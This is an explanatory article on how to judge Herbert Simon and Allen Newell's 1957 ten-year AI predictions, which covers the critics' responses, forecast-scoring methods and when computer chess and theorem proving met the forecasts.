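# How to score early AI forecasts that came true after their deadlines

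## The four predictions of 1957

Some early forecasts about artificial intelligence named events that did take place, but decades later than predicted. These are harder to judge than forecasts that simply failed. A much-cited case is a set of four predictions that Herbert Simon made in November 1957, speaking for himself and his colleague Allen Newell. Each named something that computers would bring about within ten years. By the 1967 deadline, hardly anyone accepted that any of the four had come true. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still disagree about whether the predictions' record counts as a failure, a success or something in between.

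### The speakers and the talk

Simon trained as a political scientist and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. He studied how people in organisations make decisions with limited information and time to think, and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. By 1955, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, he had come to believe that understanding decisions required a theory of human problem solving, and that only computers would make one possible.

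Newell, eleven years younger, had studied physics and then joined the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Simon (1997) recalled in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, that the two met early in 1952 and quickly found a shared interest in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. In September 1954 Newell heard a talk about a running program that learned to recognise letters, and immediately decided to study human thinking by simulating it. He moved to Pittsburgh in early 1955 to build a chess machine with Simon and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. The project shifted from chess to geometry and then to logic, and produced the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs of theorems. The three had simulated it by hand by December 1955 and had it running on a computer in the summer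 of 1956, a little over a year before the 1957 talk.

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's members applied mathematics to problems such as production scheduling. The journal *Operations Research* printed the address early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In the abstract, Simon and Newell (1958) described the content as joint work, with a joke from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau. The predictions therefore belong to both men, although most later writers attribute them to Simon alone.

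In his main argument, Simon distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. An analyst can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it with a known procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured, because the goal is vague, the important variables are words, or no practical procedure exists. Operations research had done little for these problems. Simon told his audience that this was about to change, because researchers now knew how to program computers to search heuristically, as people do. The four predictions were his estimate of how fast the change would come.

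### What the predictions said

He introduced them as predictions "to be realized within the next ten years", and then repeated the phrase "within ten years" in each one:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
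4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Scoring the predictions requires their exact wording, which some copies cut short. The economics blog Conversable Economist, which reprints long extracts from the talk, ends the fourth prediction at "qualitative statements". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted all four predictions in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field issued by RAND. Psychologists in 1957 already stated many of their theories in qualitative terms, so the shortened prediction would have been close to true when the talk was given. The full version requires the statements to be about programs, which was a new and contentious idea of what a psychological theory is. Even so, allowing qualitative statements makes the prediction easier to fulfil,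 since a psychologist could satisfy it without writing any code.

The qualifying clause in the chess prediction makes the forecast conditional. If the chess authorities had barred machines from competing, the absence of a machine champion in 1967 would not have counted against Simon. The clause also suggests that by "champion" he meant the holder of a title won in competition, not merely the strongest player in the world, though he did not say so explicitly.

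Within a year, the forecasters had loosened their wording. Dreyfus quotes a 1958 paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon recalled having predicted "an important mathematical theorem" and music "regarded as aesthetically significant". This version omits the word "new" from the theorem prediction and the mention of critics from the music prediction. They added that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed. A scorer has to pick one version, and the original is the sensible choice because it came first and is more specific.

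The talk contained a fifth, much larger claim. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would match the range open to the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon gave no explicit timeline for this. He reads it as optimism about the next few decades, largely because of the ten-year predictions that accompanied it. That seems a fair reading of Simon's mood, but the claim should not be counted with the other four because it has no deadline to score it against.

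### What programs could do in 1957

Simon based the predictions on recent work and the speed of progress. He warned his audience that successful examples of heuristic programs "are still very few", and described most of them. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. At least one computer designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the finished design. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others could handle "the rudiments of chess". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that Simon believed was in the counterpoint of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century composer. A judge he considered competent had told him the music was aesthetically interesting.

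The best documented example was his own. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described testing the Logic Theorist on JOHNNIAC, a RAND computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic, and then presented the first 52 theorems of its second chapter in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73 percent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, though a few took up to 45.

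Two further trials showed how much the program depended on that order. With its earlier results in memory, it had proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the researchers erased those results and left only the axioms, it failed to find a proof. When they restored a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. Newell and his colleagues counted this in the program's favour, since people also find a hard problem easier when someone supplies the intermediate steps. But it also gives forecasters a reason to expect less of the program on undiscovered mathematics, where no human author has arranged the problems so that each is a short step from the last.

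The theorems were also easy, and their proofs had been in print for decades. Newell and his colleagues compared them in difficulty to high school geometry. They still considered heuristic search essential, and estimated that their main exhaustive alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. But Dreyfus notes that a later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics.

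Chess was further behind. Dreyfus reports that in 1955 Newell surveyed the mechanisms a chess program might use and found them too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. The following year a group at Los Alamos produced a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In about 1957 a team at IBM under Alex Bernstein wrote what History of Information lists as the first complete chess program, which could beat an inexperienced opponent. The first report of a full working program did not appear until 1958, according to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*. So when Simon predicted a machine world champion, the best evidence he had was a program that could sometimes beat a novice.

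Each of the four predictions had some starting point of this kind. The Logic Theorist was the starting point for the theorem prediction and also for the psychology prediction, since Simon's group was using it to predict how people solve such problems. The ILLIAC was the starting point for the music prediction. But all four goals were still very far off, and Simon's examples did not measure how quickly anyone was approaching them. One working program shows that a task is possible in a simple form, but estimating the rate of progress requires results from at least two points in time, and most of these programs were too new to supply a second. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions within months, and Simon and Newell (1958) answered him point by point in *Letter to the Editor*.

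### Why the record is hard to score

The clearest example is chess, for which Simon allowed ten years. On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. If that match counts as fulfilment, the prediction took about 39.5 years to come true, nearly four times as long as Simon allowed and almost three decades past his deadline. Scoring it requires a few concepts from the study of forecasting.

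A forecast's deadline is the date by which it says the event will have happened. All four predictions had a deadline of November 1967, and Dreyfus was already looking forward to the tenth anniversary as the day to compare the vision with reality. The fulfilment date is the date when, in a scorer's judgment, the event happened, whether before or after the deadline.

To settle on a fulfilment date, a scorer needs resolution criteria, which are stated conditions for deciding whether the forecast has come true. Old forecasts often lack them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead and found many of them too vague to check. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but not a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988,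 because its makers never said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Simon's chess prediction is much closer to the carbon dioxide forecast. His other three depend on the words "important", "considerable" and "most", and he named no one to judge them except, for the music, unspecified critics. Modern forecasters put much more work into their criteria but still don't always get a clear answer. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, although some of the rest had not yet come due (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

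Timing forecasts also come in different forms. A date forecast gives a best guess at when something will happen, sometimes with a range. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years (quoted in Muehlhauser's earlier study). A probability forecast fixes the date and states how likely the event is by then, such as a 70 percent chance of a machine chess champion by November 1967.

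Simon's predictions fit neither form. "Within ten years" is an upper limit, and a forecaster who is fairly sure that a machine will be champion by then must think it more likely than not to happen sooner. Simon's best guess, if he had one, was probably shorter than ten years, in which case comparing 39.5 years with ten slightly understates his error. He also gave no probability. He said that he was "willing to make" the predictions, which could mean that he was nearly certain or only that he thought them a good bet. The difference matters because, as Muehlhauser explains, if half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence in each but a poor one for someone who claimed 90 percent.

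A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One common rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Simon had given his chess prediction a probability of 90 percent. No machine had become champion by November 1967, so his score would have been 0.9 squared, or 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. At 60 percent, it would have been 0.36. This rule is proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. But the score depends only on that probability and whether the event happened by the deadline. Simon would have received the same 0.81 if a machine had taken the title in 1968 or if no machine had ever learned to play chess well.

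## What Simon and his critics said about the missed deadlines

Critics objected to the four predictions within months of the talk, compared them with actual progress as the deadline approached, and kept citing them for decades after it passed. Simon still defended them at 82, although by then he had begun to describe them in rather different words.

### Bellman's letter and the reply

Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND and had introduced dynamic programming, wrote a letter about the predictions that *Operations Research* received on 20 March 1958. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958) offered mock advice to anyone who hoped to become a prophet with honour in his own time and country: "Never make negative predictions." Bellman called this the Principle of Optimism.

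The joke depends on a real difference between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. A single success disproves the forecast that machines will never do something and proves the forecast that they one day will. No amount of waiting proves the pessimist right, and the optimist can answer every failure by asking for more time. An optimist who gives no date therefore runs no risk of being proved wrong. Simon took that risk with the four predictions by giving each of them ten years, but not with his larger claim about what machines would do "in a visible future".

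Bellman also objected to Simon's vocabulary. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he thought it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean for a machine. Bellman's own wording was fairly loose. His summary of the predictions, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), refers to "worthwhile music" and to a computer dethroning the "current" world chess champion. Simon had specified music that critics would accept, and had not specified which champion the computer had to beat.

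Simon and Newell (1958), in their *Reply*, took Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Nobody could show in 1958 that the predictions were incorrect, because they had more than nine years left to run. A forecast can also cause a sensation and still come true. To the charge of irresponsibility, Simon and Newell answered that they had given no special explanation of their words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein). This answer makes the predictions harder to fulfil, because a scorer can fairly require a machine that "discovers" a theorem to do what we would call discovering in a person.

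### Dreyfus's check two years early

Dreyfus first presented his criticisms in an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the written version followed in December 1965. He accepted that it was too early for a definitive test, but with eight of the ten years gone, he thought enough time had passed to compare the predictions with what researchers had achieved. In effect he was measuring pace, which is progress so far as a share of the progress a forecast implies by the same date.

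Dreyfus thought progress in chess was close to zero. A machine that was going to be world champion in 1967 ought to have been a strong player by 1965, but with the championship "only two years away", as he remarked, he could find no program that played even at amateur level. The program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The Los Alamos program had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board nine years before Dreyfus wrote, and the only improvement he could see since then was that programs now used a full-sized board, though they played poorly on it.

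Dreyfus was just as unimpressed by progress on theorems. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had written in a review that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had discovered a new proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The theorem was the *pons asinorum*, a schoolbook result about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus in about AD 300.

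Dreyfus saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty across the field. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed that work and thought its first year had misled people because researchers quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Gelernter made a forecast even closer to Simon's. In 1960 he observed that three years earlier most people had not expected his geometry program to exist by then, and that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three more years. According to Dreyfus, no machine had done so by the end of 1963.

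This way of checking a forecast assumes that progress is fairly steady. A field can also advance in jumps, and then eight slow years are weak evidence about the next two. In this case they were enough evidence, because programs that had lost to a child would have needed an extraordinary jump to beat the world champion by 1967, and no such jump happened.

Dreyfus also made a more personal accusation, that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their chess program was losing, and that Simon then published an article in 1962 giving the impression that the chess prediction had almost come true. He complained that expectations had meanwhile kept rising. A Russian cyberneticist had called Simon's ten-year estimate conservative, and Fred Gruenberger of RAND had suggested that a world champion was too modest a goal.

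### Papert's answer

Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, drafted a long rebuttal to Dreyfus in January 1968, two months after the deadline. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus "does not directly criticise Simon for this optimism" and that Dreyfus's main charge was concealment. Papert answered that charge from the published record. The 1962 article described an experiment in which people followed written rules to find checkmating combinations, and Simon called the rules a program only by analogy. Four months later, in February 1963, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how mediocre machine chess was. Dreyfus accused them of silence, then quoted that account a few pages later.

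Papert also corrected the story of the elegant geometry proof, which Ashby had praised and Dreyfus had belittled as the work of a machine. In 1956 Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for finding proofs in geometry, and researchers found this one while trying out the rules by hand, before anyone had written a program. People later retold the story as if a computer had found the proof, though Gelernter's own papers never mention the theorem.

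Papert made the stronger case on concealment, since researchers trying to hide their program's weakness would hardly have called it mediocre in print. He was less convincing when he said that Dreyfus had not criticized Simon's optimism. Dreyfus was plainly criticizing the forecast when he remarked on the title match two years away and the important theorem still to be found by 1967.

Papert did not defend the forecast either. In his chapter on Simon, he insisted that nobody who understood chess programs could have read the 1962 article as suggesting that a champion was near. He added that the 1963 paper would have disillusioned anyone who thought programs were halfway there. This clears Simon of misleading his readers, but it also confirms that his 1957 chess prediction was badly off course midway to its deadline.

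Papert's more lasting objection was to Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated. He asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress, and how much of it would count as refuting him. Dreyfus had treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when a sensible answer depended on how well they played and how large the machine was. While his paper was on its way to print, a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what one with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. This is a strong argument against the claim that machines will never play championship chess, but it doesn't support the 1967 deadline, because a task that needs a million times more computing power is unlikely to be finished in ten years.

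### The missed deadline as evidence

Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972 and revised in 1979. In the 1992 version, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he still opened his main argument with a part entitled "Ten Years of Research in Artificial Intelligence (1957–1967)", the same ten years that Simon had allowed. He discusses the significance of the "Failure to Achieve Predicted Results" in one section, and examines the assumptions behind the field's "Persistent Optimism" in the next part of the book.

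In 1965 he was arguing that researchers were not on course to meet the predictions, but in the books he could take the failure as established and ask what explained it. His explanation came from the 1965 paper, where he had argued that people rely on forms of information processing that a digital computer cannot have, such as fringe awareness of things they are not deliberately attending to.

A missed deadline is weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. Suppose that an observer in 1957 thought it equally likely that a machine would become chess champion within ten years, as Simon predicted, at some later date, or never. When 1967 passes without a machine champion, "later" and "never" remain equally likely, now at one half each. Each further year without one would make "never" slightly more likely, while news of stronger programs would make "later" more likely. Dreyfus therefore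 had to rely almost entirely on his philosophical argument to get from "not by 1967" to "not at all". His own forecasts about machines should be scored by the same rules as Simon's.

### Simon looks back

In June 1994 the magazine *Omni* published *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), an interview with Simon. When the interviewer brought up AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon replied, "Starting with mine." He claimed that three of his four predictions had come true within the ten years, though he allowed that people could quibble over the word "most" in the psychology prediction. He admitted being wrong only about chess, where he was "off by a factor of four" because a computer champion would take 40 years instead of ten.

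Simon made this remark in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so it was a new forecast and not a verdict on Deep Blue. Forty years from November 1957 is November 1997, and Deep Blue won in May of that year, so he was right to within about six months. However, he had 37 years of progress to go on by then, which made the task much easier than it had been in 1957. The "factor of four" can be called a lateness ratio, the actual waiting time divided by the predicted waiting time. An encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, repeats the figure but says that Simon had predicted victory over a grandmaster, which is an easier target than the world champion.

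Simon's versions of the predictions had also changed since 1957:

| Prediction | In the 1957 talk | In the 1994 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | World champion, unless the rules bar computers | World champion |
| Mathematics | Discover and prove an important new theorem | Prove a significant theorem |
| Music | Critics accept that it has considerable aesthetic value | Music of aesthetic interest |
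| Psychology | Most theories are programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories are programs |

Simon was speaking from memory, and his changes made the mathematics and music predictions easier to fulfil but the psychology prediction harder, since he left out the alternative of qualitative statements. When Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was subjective, Simon disagreed. He had played recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was. They found it aesthetically interesting, "so that passed my test", he said.

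But in the 1957 talk, Simon had reported a competent judge's opinion that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. By the test he described in 1994, the music prediction had come true before he made it. He must have meant something more in 1957, and his original wording did require critics to find "considerable" aesthetic value in the music.

Simon's account of psychology is hard to reconcile with what he wrote elsewhere. In the mid-1990s he commented on a manuscript in which Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a computer only after they had computers of their own, from the late 1970s. Simon called their explanation of the delay convincing. He recalled that from about 1961 he and his colleagues had tried to persuade younger psychologists in his own department to join in, and that "most of them did not become believers". In 1979 he had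 estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie Mellon using the approach had probably doubled or tripled since about 1973. Unless the total number of psychologists there also grew a great deal, those using the approach can't have been a majority in 1973, six years after the deadline, even at the university where it began.

Simon gave his most emphatic defence in an email of 24 September 1998 to William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, who had asked where the chess prediction appeared in print (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon supplied the reference and urged him to read the whole article. He also called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons, if he were in the equivalent position today.

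Simon seems to have considered the delay in chess minor. Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, describes him as pleased in 1997 that events had vindicated his prediction, and quick to point out that 30 years instead of ten was a small error. The wait was actually 39.5 years, about 30 years past the deadline, so either he or Gobet confused the overrun with the whole wait. Gobet adds that Simon was disappointed that the machine had won by brute force, although Simon gave more credit to its chess knowledge in an article he wrote with Toshinori Munakata that summer.

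Simon gave more than one defence in these statements, and a colleague recalled another. He could say that he had been right about where computers were heading, that his reasoning was sound on the evidence of 1957, or that the predictions did some good by giving researchers a goal. These are different claims, so each needs its own test.

### Was he right about the direction?

Simon was right that computers would become capable of championship chess. How much credit he deserves for this depends on how many informed people in 1957 would have denied it. If most experts thought it impossible, he saw something they had missed. If they thought it possible but distant, only the date set his forecast apart, and it was wrong. Simon was not even alone on the date, since the Russian called ten years conservative.

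Defending Simon on the grounds that he got the direction right also ignores part of what he said. He repeated "within ten years" in every prediction. Without those words, his statement about chess would have been just as true if the machine had won in 2050, and becomes the safe, undated optimism that Bellman was joking about.

Simon claimed to have been right about more than the general direction. By his own count in 1994, three predictions had come true on time and the fourth would come true late. In 2019, Acquisition Talk counted only one success, the late one in chess. The two agree about chess, so the difference between "highly successful" and a poor record comes almost entirely from the other three predictions. Defending the whole set requires showing that those three came true as he worded them in 1957.

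### Was the reasoning sound in 1957?

When Simon wrote that he would make the predictions again "for the same reasons", he was defending his reasoning. A forecaster can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong, so a fair test of Simon's reasoning should use only what people could have known at the time.

Simon has a partial defense here. Brey (2001) finds it easy to understand why people took such forecasts seriously, since the possibilities of computers seemed limitless and researchers had many early successes. Also, few people in 1957 knew more about heuristic programs than Simon and Newell.

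But Simon's examples supported "possible" much better than "within ten years", and Newell had expressed doubts about chess in 1955, only two years before the prediction. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, remembered laughing at the prediction. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes him as saying that he had read about the RAND chess program and saw nothing in it like the play needed even at master level. His memory is unreliable on some details, since he misdates the talk to 1956, and his reaction may have hardened with hindsight. Still, his objection required only a knowledge of chess, which anyone could have got by asking a master.

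In the 1994 interview Simon mentioned one further reason, which he called his alibi. He had found the field so exciting that he expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, and it never came. The expectation was reasonable, but he did not give it as a ground for the predictions in 1957. If he had said then that the date depended on much more effort, listeners could have judged how likely that was, and by the early 1960s they could have seen that it wasn't happening.

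It is also doubtful that more effort would have been enough. Simon and Munakata's half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) puts Deep Blue's search at about 18 billion positions in three minutes. JOHNNIAC, at 15,000 operations a second, could perform 2.7 million operations in the same time. Deep Blue therefore examined more than 6,000 positions for every operation JOHNNIAC could perform. Computers had improved a great deal by 1967, but they were still far slower than Deep Blue.

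Simon would have answered that he never expected a machine to win by searching so widely. He told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than about 100 possibilities, so a program that chose moves the way they do would not need a fast computer. But nobody knew how to write such a program. Berliner spent years on the problem and concluded that there had been no real hope of a machine playing like a human until machines could learn for themselves. If he was right, adding researchers in the 1960s would mostly have meant running into the same obstacle sooner.

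Others who reasoned the same way as Simon were also wrong. Gelernter went from one surprising success to a three-year forecast, and the early translation researchers went from a productive first year to the belief that a working system was close. Dreyfus picked these cases because they suited his argument, so they show that Simon was not alone in his mistake, but not how often such forecasts fail. Bar-Hillel's explanation fits all of them: people solve the easy parts of a problem first, so early progress makes the remaining work look shorter than it is. Simon had less excuse for missing this as the 1960s went on, yet Brey reports that by 1965 he was predicting that computers would be able to do any task humans could by 1985.

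### Were the predictions useful as goals?

Berliner discussed the chess prediction with Simon in later years. He recalled that Simon always answered that such predictions are important for science because they "galvanized the field" towards certain goals. Simon would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight as another example. Berliner thought the prediction had not been very scientific, but that without people like Simon, probably nobody would have tried to build programs that played in a human style.

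This defends making the forecast, not its accuracy. A manager who tells a team that a project will take six months may get it finished in nine instead of twelve. The estimate would then have been useful but still wrong. Leonardo's drawings are an odd comparison because they gave people something to aim at but included no date by which anyone would fly.

The evidence that the prediction galvanised anyone is mixed. Simon hired George Baylor, a student who had beaten him at chess, to work on chess programs, and he encouraged Berliner to come to Carnegie Mellon. The university became a centre of computer chess, and Murray Campbell, a researcher associated with it, later worked on Deep Blue at IBM. But Berliner had laughed at the prediction, and he credited a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT with encouraging him to start work on computer chess. Carnegie Mellon could have built a strong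 group through hiring and teaching without the prediction.

The strongest evidence against this defence comes from Simon. In 1994 he excused the missed deadline by saying that the great increase in effort on computer chess had failed to appear. If the prediction was meant to bring about that increase, then by his own account it did not work, so the two defences weaken each other. A passage in his autobiography, quoted by Gobet, is also hard to reconcile with the idea of setting goals for a field. Describing his own life as a search, Simon wrote that any goals in it "do not so much guide the search as emerge from it".

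A forecast that serves as a goal may help the researchers who are trying to meet it but mislead everyone else who relies on it. Acquisition Talk accepts that optimism can motivate people to take on big problems, but warns against locking in plans or reorganising institutions based on it. Simon's audience advised companies and governments on how to make decisions, and he told them that computers would soon handle kinds of decisions that their own methods could not. He called his four statements predictions, explained what he based them on, and gave no indication that they were targets, so it is fair to score them as estimates.

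## Deciding whether and when each prediction came true

Before scoring the four predictions as estimates, a scorer has to determine when each one came true, if it did. Simon left no resolution criteria beyond the sentences themselves, so the scorer has to supply some now, already knowing what happened. It helps to decide what each word of the original sentence requires before listing the events that might meet those requirements. The scorer then takes three dates from that list: the earliest that a reasonable reader could defend, the latest, and a central one based on the ordinary sense of the words. The choice between them hardly matters if they are close together, but if they are decades apart, the scorer should give the whole range, because any single date would mostly reflect how strictly he or she had read the wording.

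Scorers also need to settle the starting date. Simon spoke in November 1957, but the address was printed in 1958, and some scorers count from then. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an unsigned online scorecard, dates the chess prediction to 1958 and its predicted arrival to 1968. The choice matters little here because a machine took nearly 40 years to win the title, but it would have decided the verdict if one had won in January 1968. The talk is the better starting point, since Simon's "next ten years" began when he said it.

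### Chess

The first machine with a serious claim to grandmaster strength was Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built in 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the students, described its best result in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, Deep Thought scored 6.5 points out of 8 in a tournament that included a former world champion, and tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles. It beat Bent Larsen, who became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Its results varied a good deal. In August, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, it had tied for eighteenth at the US Open, hampered by hardware and software faults.

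Hsu put Deep Thought's performance over 25 games at about 2660 on the American rating scale, and Garry Kasparov's rating at 2830 to 2860. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 170 to 200 points lower can expect to score about a quarter of the points. Kasparov won both of his games against Deep Thought in 1989. The 1988 results therefore do not fulfil Simon's prediction. They would fulfil the easier version in the encyclopedia entry, which has him predicting victory over a grandmaster, and a scorer who relied on that entry would report that the prediction took 31 years to come true.

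IBM hired members of the team in 1989, and the machine they built there became Deep Blue. In February 1996 it won the opening game of a six-game match against Kasparov in Philadelphia, which IBM's *Deep Blue* describes as a computer's first win against a reigning world champion under regular time controls. Kasparov won the match 4–2, as the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* records. Winning one game of a lost match does not make a computer chess champion, so the prediction did not come true on this date either.

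That leaves the rematch, which Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½ on 11 May 1997. The organisers of Carnegie Mellon's Fredkin Prize accepted this result as meeting their condition for a $100,000 award, which was for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, Hsu and two colleagues shared the money. The prize's founders had set the condition 17 years earlier, before they knew which machine would win or when. It still needed some interpretation, since the organisers evidently did not think that the single game of 1996 had met it.

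The Fredkin condition was about beating a champion, though, and Simon had predicted that a computer would *be* the champion. The 1997 match was a six-game exhibition with no title at stake, so Kasparov remained champion after losing it, just as he would have if a human grandmaster had beaten him. AGIRecord blurs this distinction when it refers to Deep Blue taking "the world title".

Simon's clause about the rules can excuse a failure, but it can't make a match without a title count as a championship. It also doesn't excuse missing the original deadline, because in 1967 the strongest program could beat most casual players but lacked the skill to win the title.

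By the 1990s the clause may have had some force. In 1993 FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted a rule that computers in human tournaments could receive only special computer prizes. FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers* do not mention the world championship, but a machine that cannot take first prize presumably cannot take the title either. Deep Thought had already been ineligible for prize money when it tied for first in a 1988 tournament. FIDE did not control Kasparov's title, because he had broken with the federation in 1993 and played for the title under a rival body. Machines were therefore not clearly banned from becoming champion, but they had been given no way to do so.

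On 6 October 1997, Sullivan (1997) posted the four predictions to an internet mailing list under the title *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* and tried to resolve each of them. He thought the chess prediction had "arguably happened" because most people considered Kasparov the best human player, although no major chess organisation had recognised his match against Deep Blue as a championship. Crocker (1997) replied under the same title that day and wanted to wait a few more years before deciding. He argued that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have lost to someone with a very different style, such as Mikhail Tal or Vasily Smyslov, and might not even have survived the qualifying rounds for the world championship.

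Crocker had some of his facts wrong. Anatoly Karpov, not Kasparov, was FIDE's champion in 1997, and Tal had died five years earlier. Preparing for a single opponent is also normal in title matches between people. But his main point is still a good one, because a human challenger has to beat a series of strong players before meeting the champion, while Deep Blue won one match against one man by a single point. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, was also unsure how strong it was. He recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that even going into the last game, he had thought a draw the most likely result. After the match, IBM turned down Kasparov's request for a rematch because it felt it had achieved its goal. A scorer can reasonably conclude that nobody knew whether a computer was the strongest player in the world in May 1997.

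Later matches removed the doubt. In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, a few weeks after Kramnik had reunited the two rival world titles. This was another exhibition, but by then there was only one world champion, and few people still expected the best human to win. After the "silicon victory", Benjamin (2007), a grandmaster who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, answered readers' questions about how to make such matches fairer to the human.

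May 1997 is therefore both the earliest and the central date for chess, a wait of 39.5 years. The latest date, for a scorer who shares Crocker's doubts, is December 2006, a wait of 49 years. A literal scorer can also say that the prediction has never come true, because no computer has held the title. That reading is defensible but not very useful, because it depends almost entirely on how chess organisations treat machines, while Simon's subject was how well machines play. Scorers who credit Deep Blue should say that they have replaced "be the champion" with "beat the champion in a match".

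### The mathematical theorem

The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Simon and Newell told Bellman that they used such words exactly as people use them of humans, which matters most for "discover". Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but nobody says he discovered it, because Fermat had stated it more than 350 years before. On a strict reading, the computer must come up with both the statement and the proof. On a looser reading, finding the proof is enough, since nobody knows a statement is a theorem until someone proves it.

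The first ten years produced few candidates. Simon counted this prediction as fulfilled on time, but the Logic Theorist's proofs and the geometry proof that Ashby praised were all of old theorems. When Sullivan tried in 1997 to recall anything that might count, the earliest example he mentioned was the four-colour theorem.

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, then used a computer to check that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. The problem was famous enough to pass as important, and no one could have finished the calculations by hand. But people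 supplied the statement and the plan of the proof, and the computer only worked through the cases they gave it. A scorer who counts 1976 as the fulfilment date has to ignore the word "discover" in the forecast and interpret "prove" generously.

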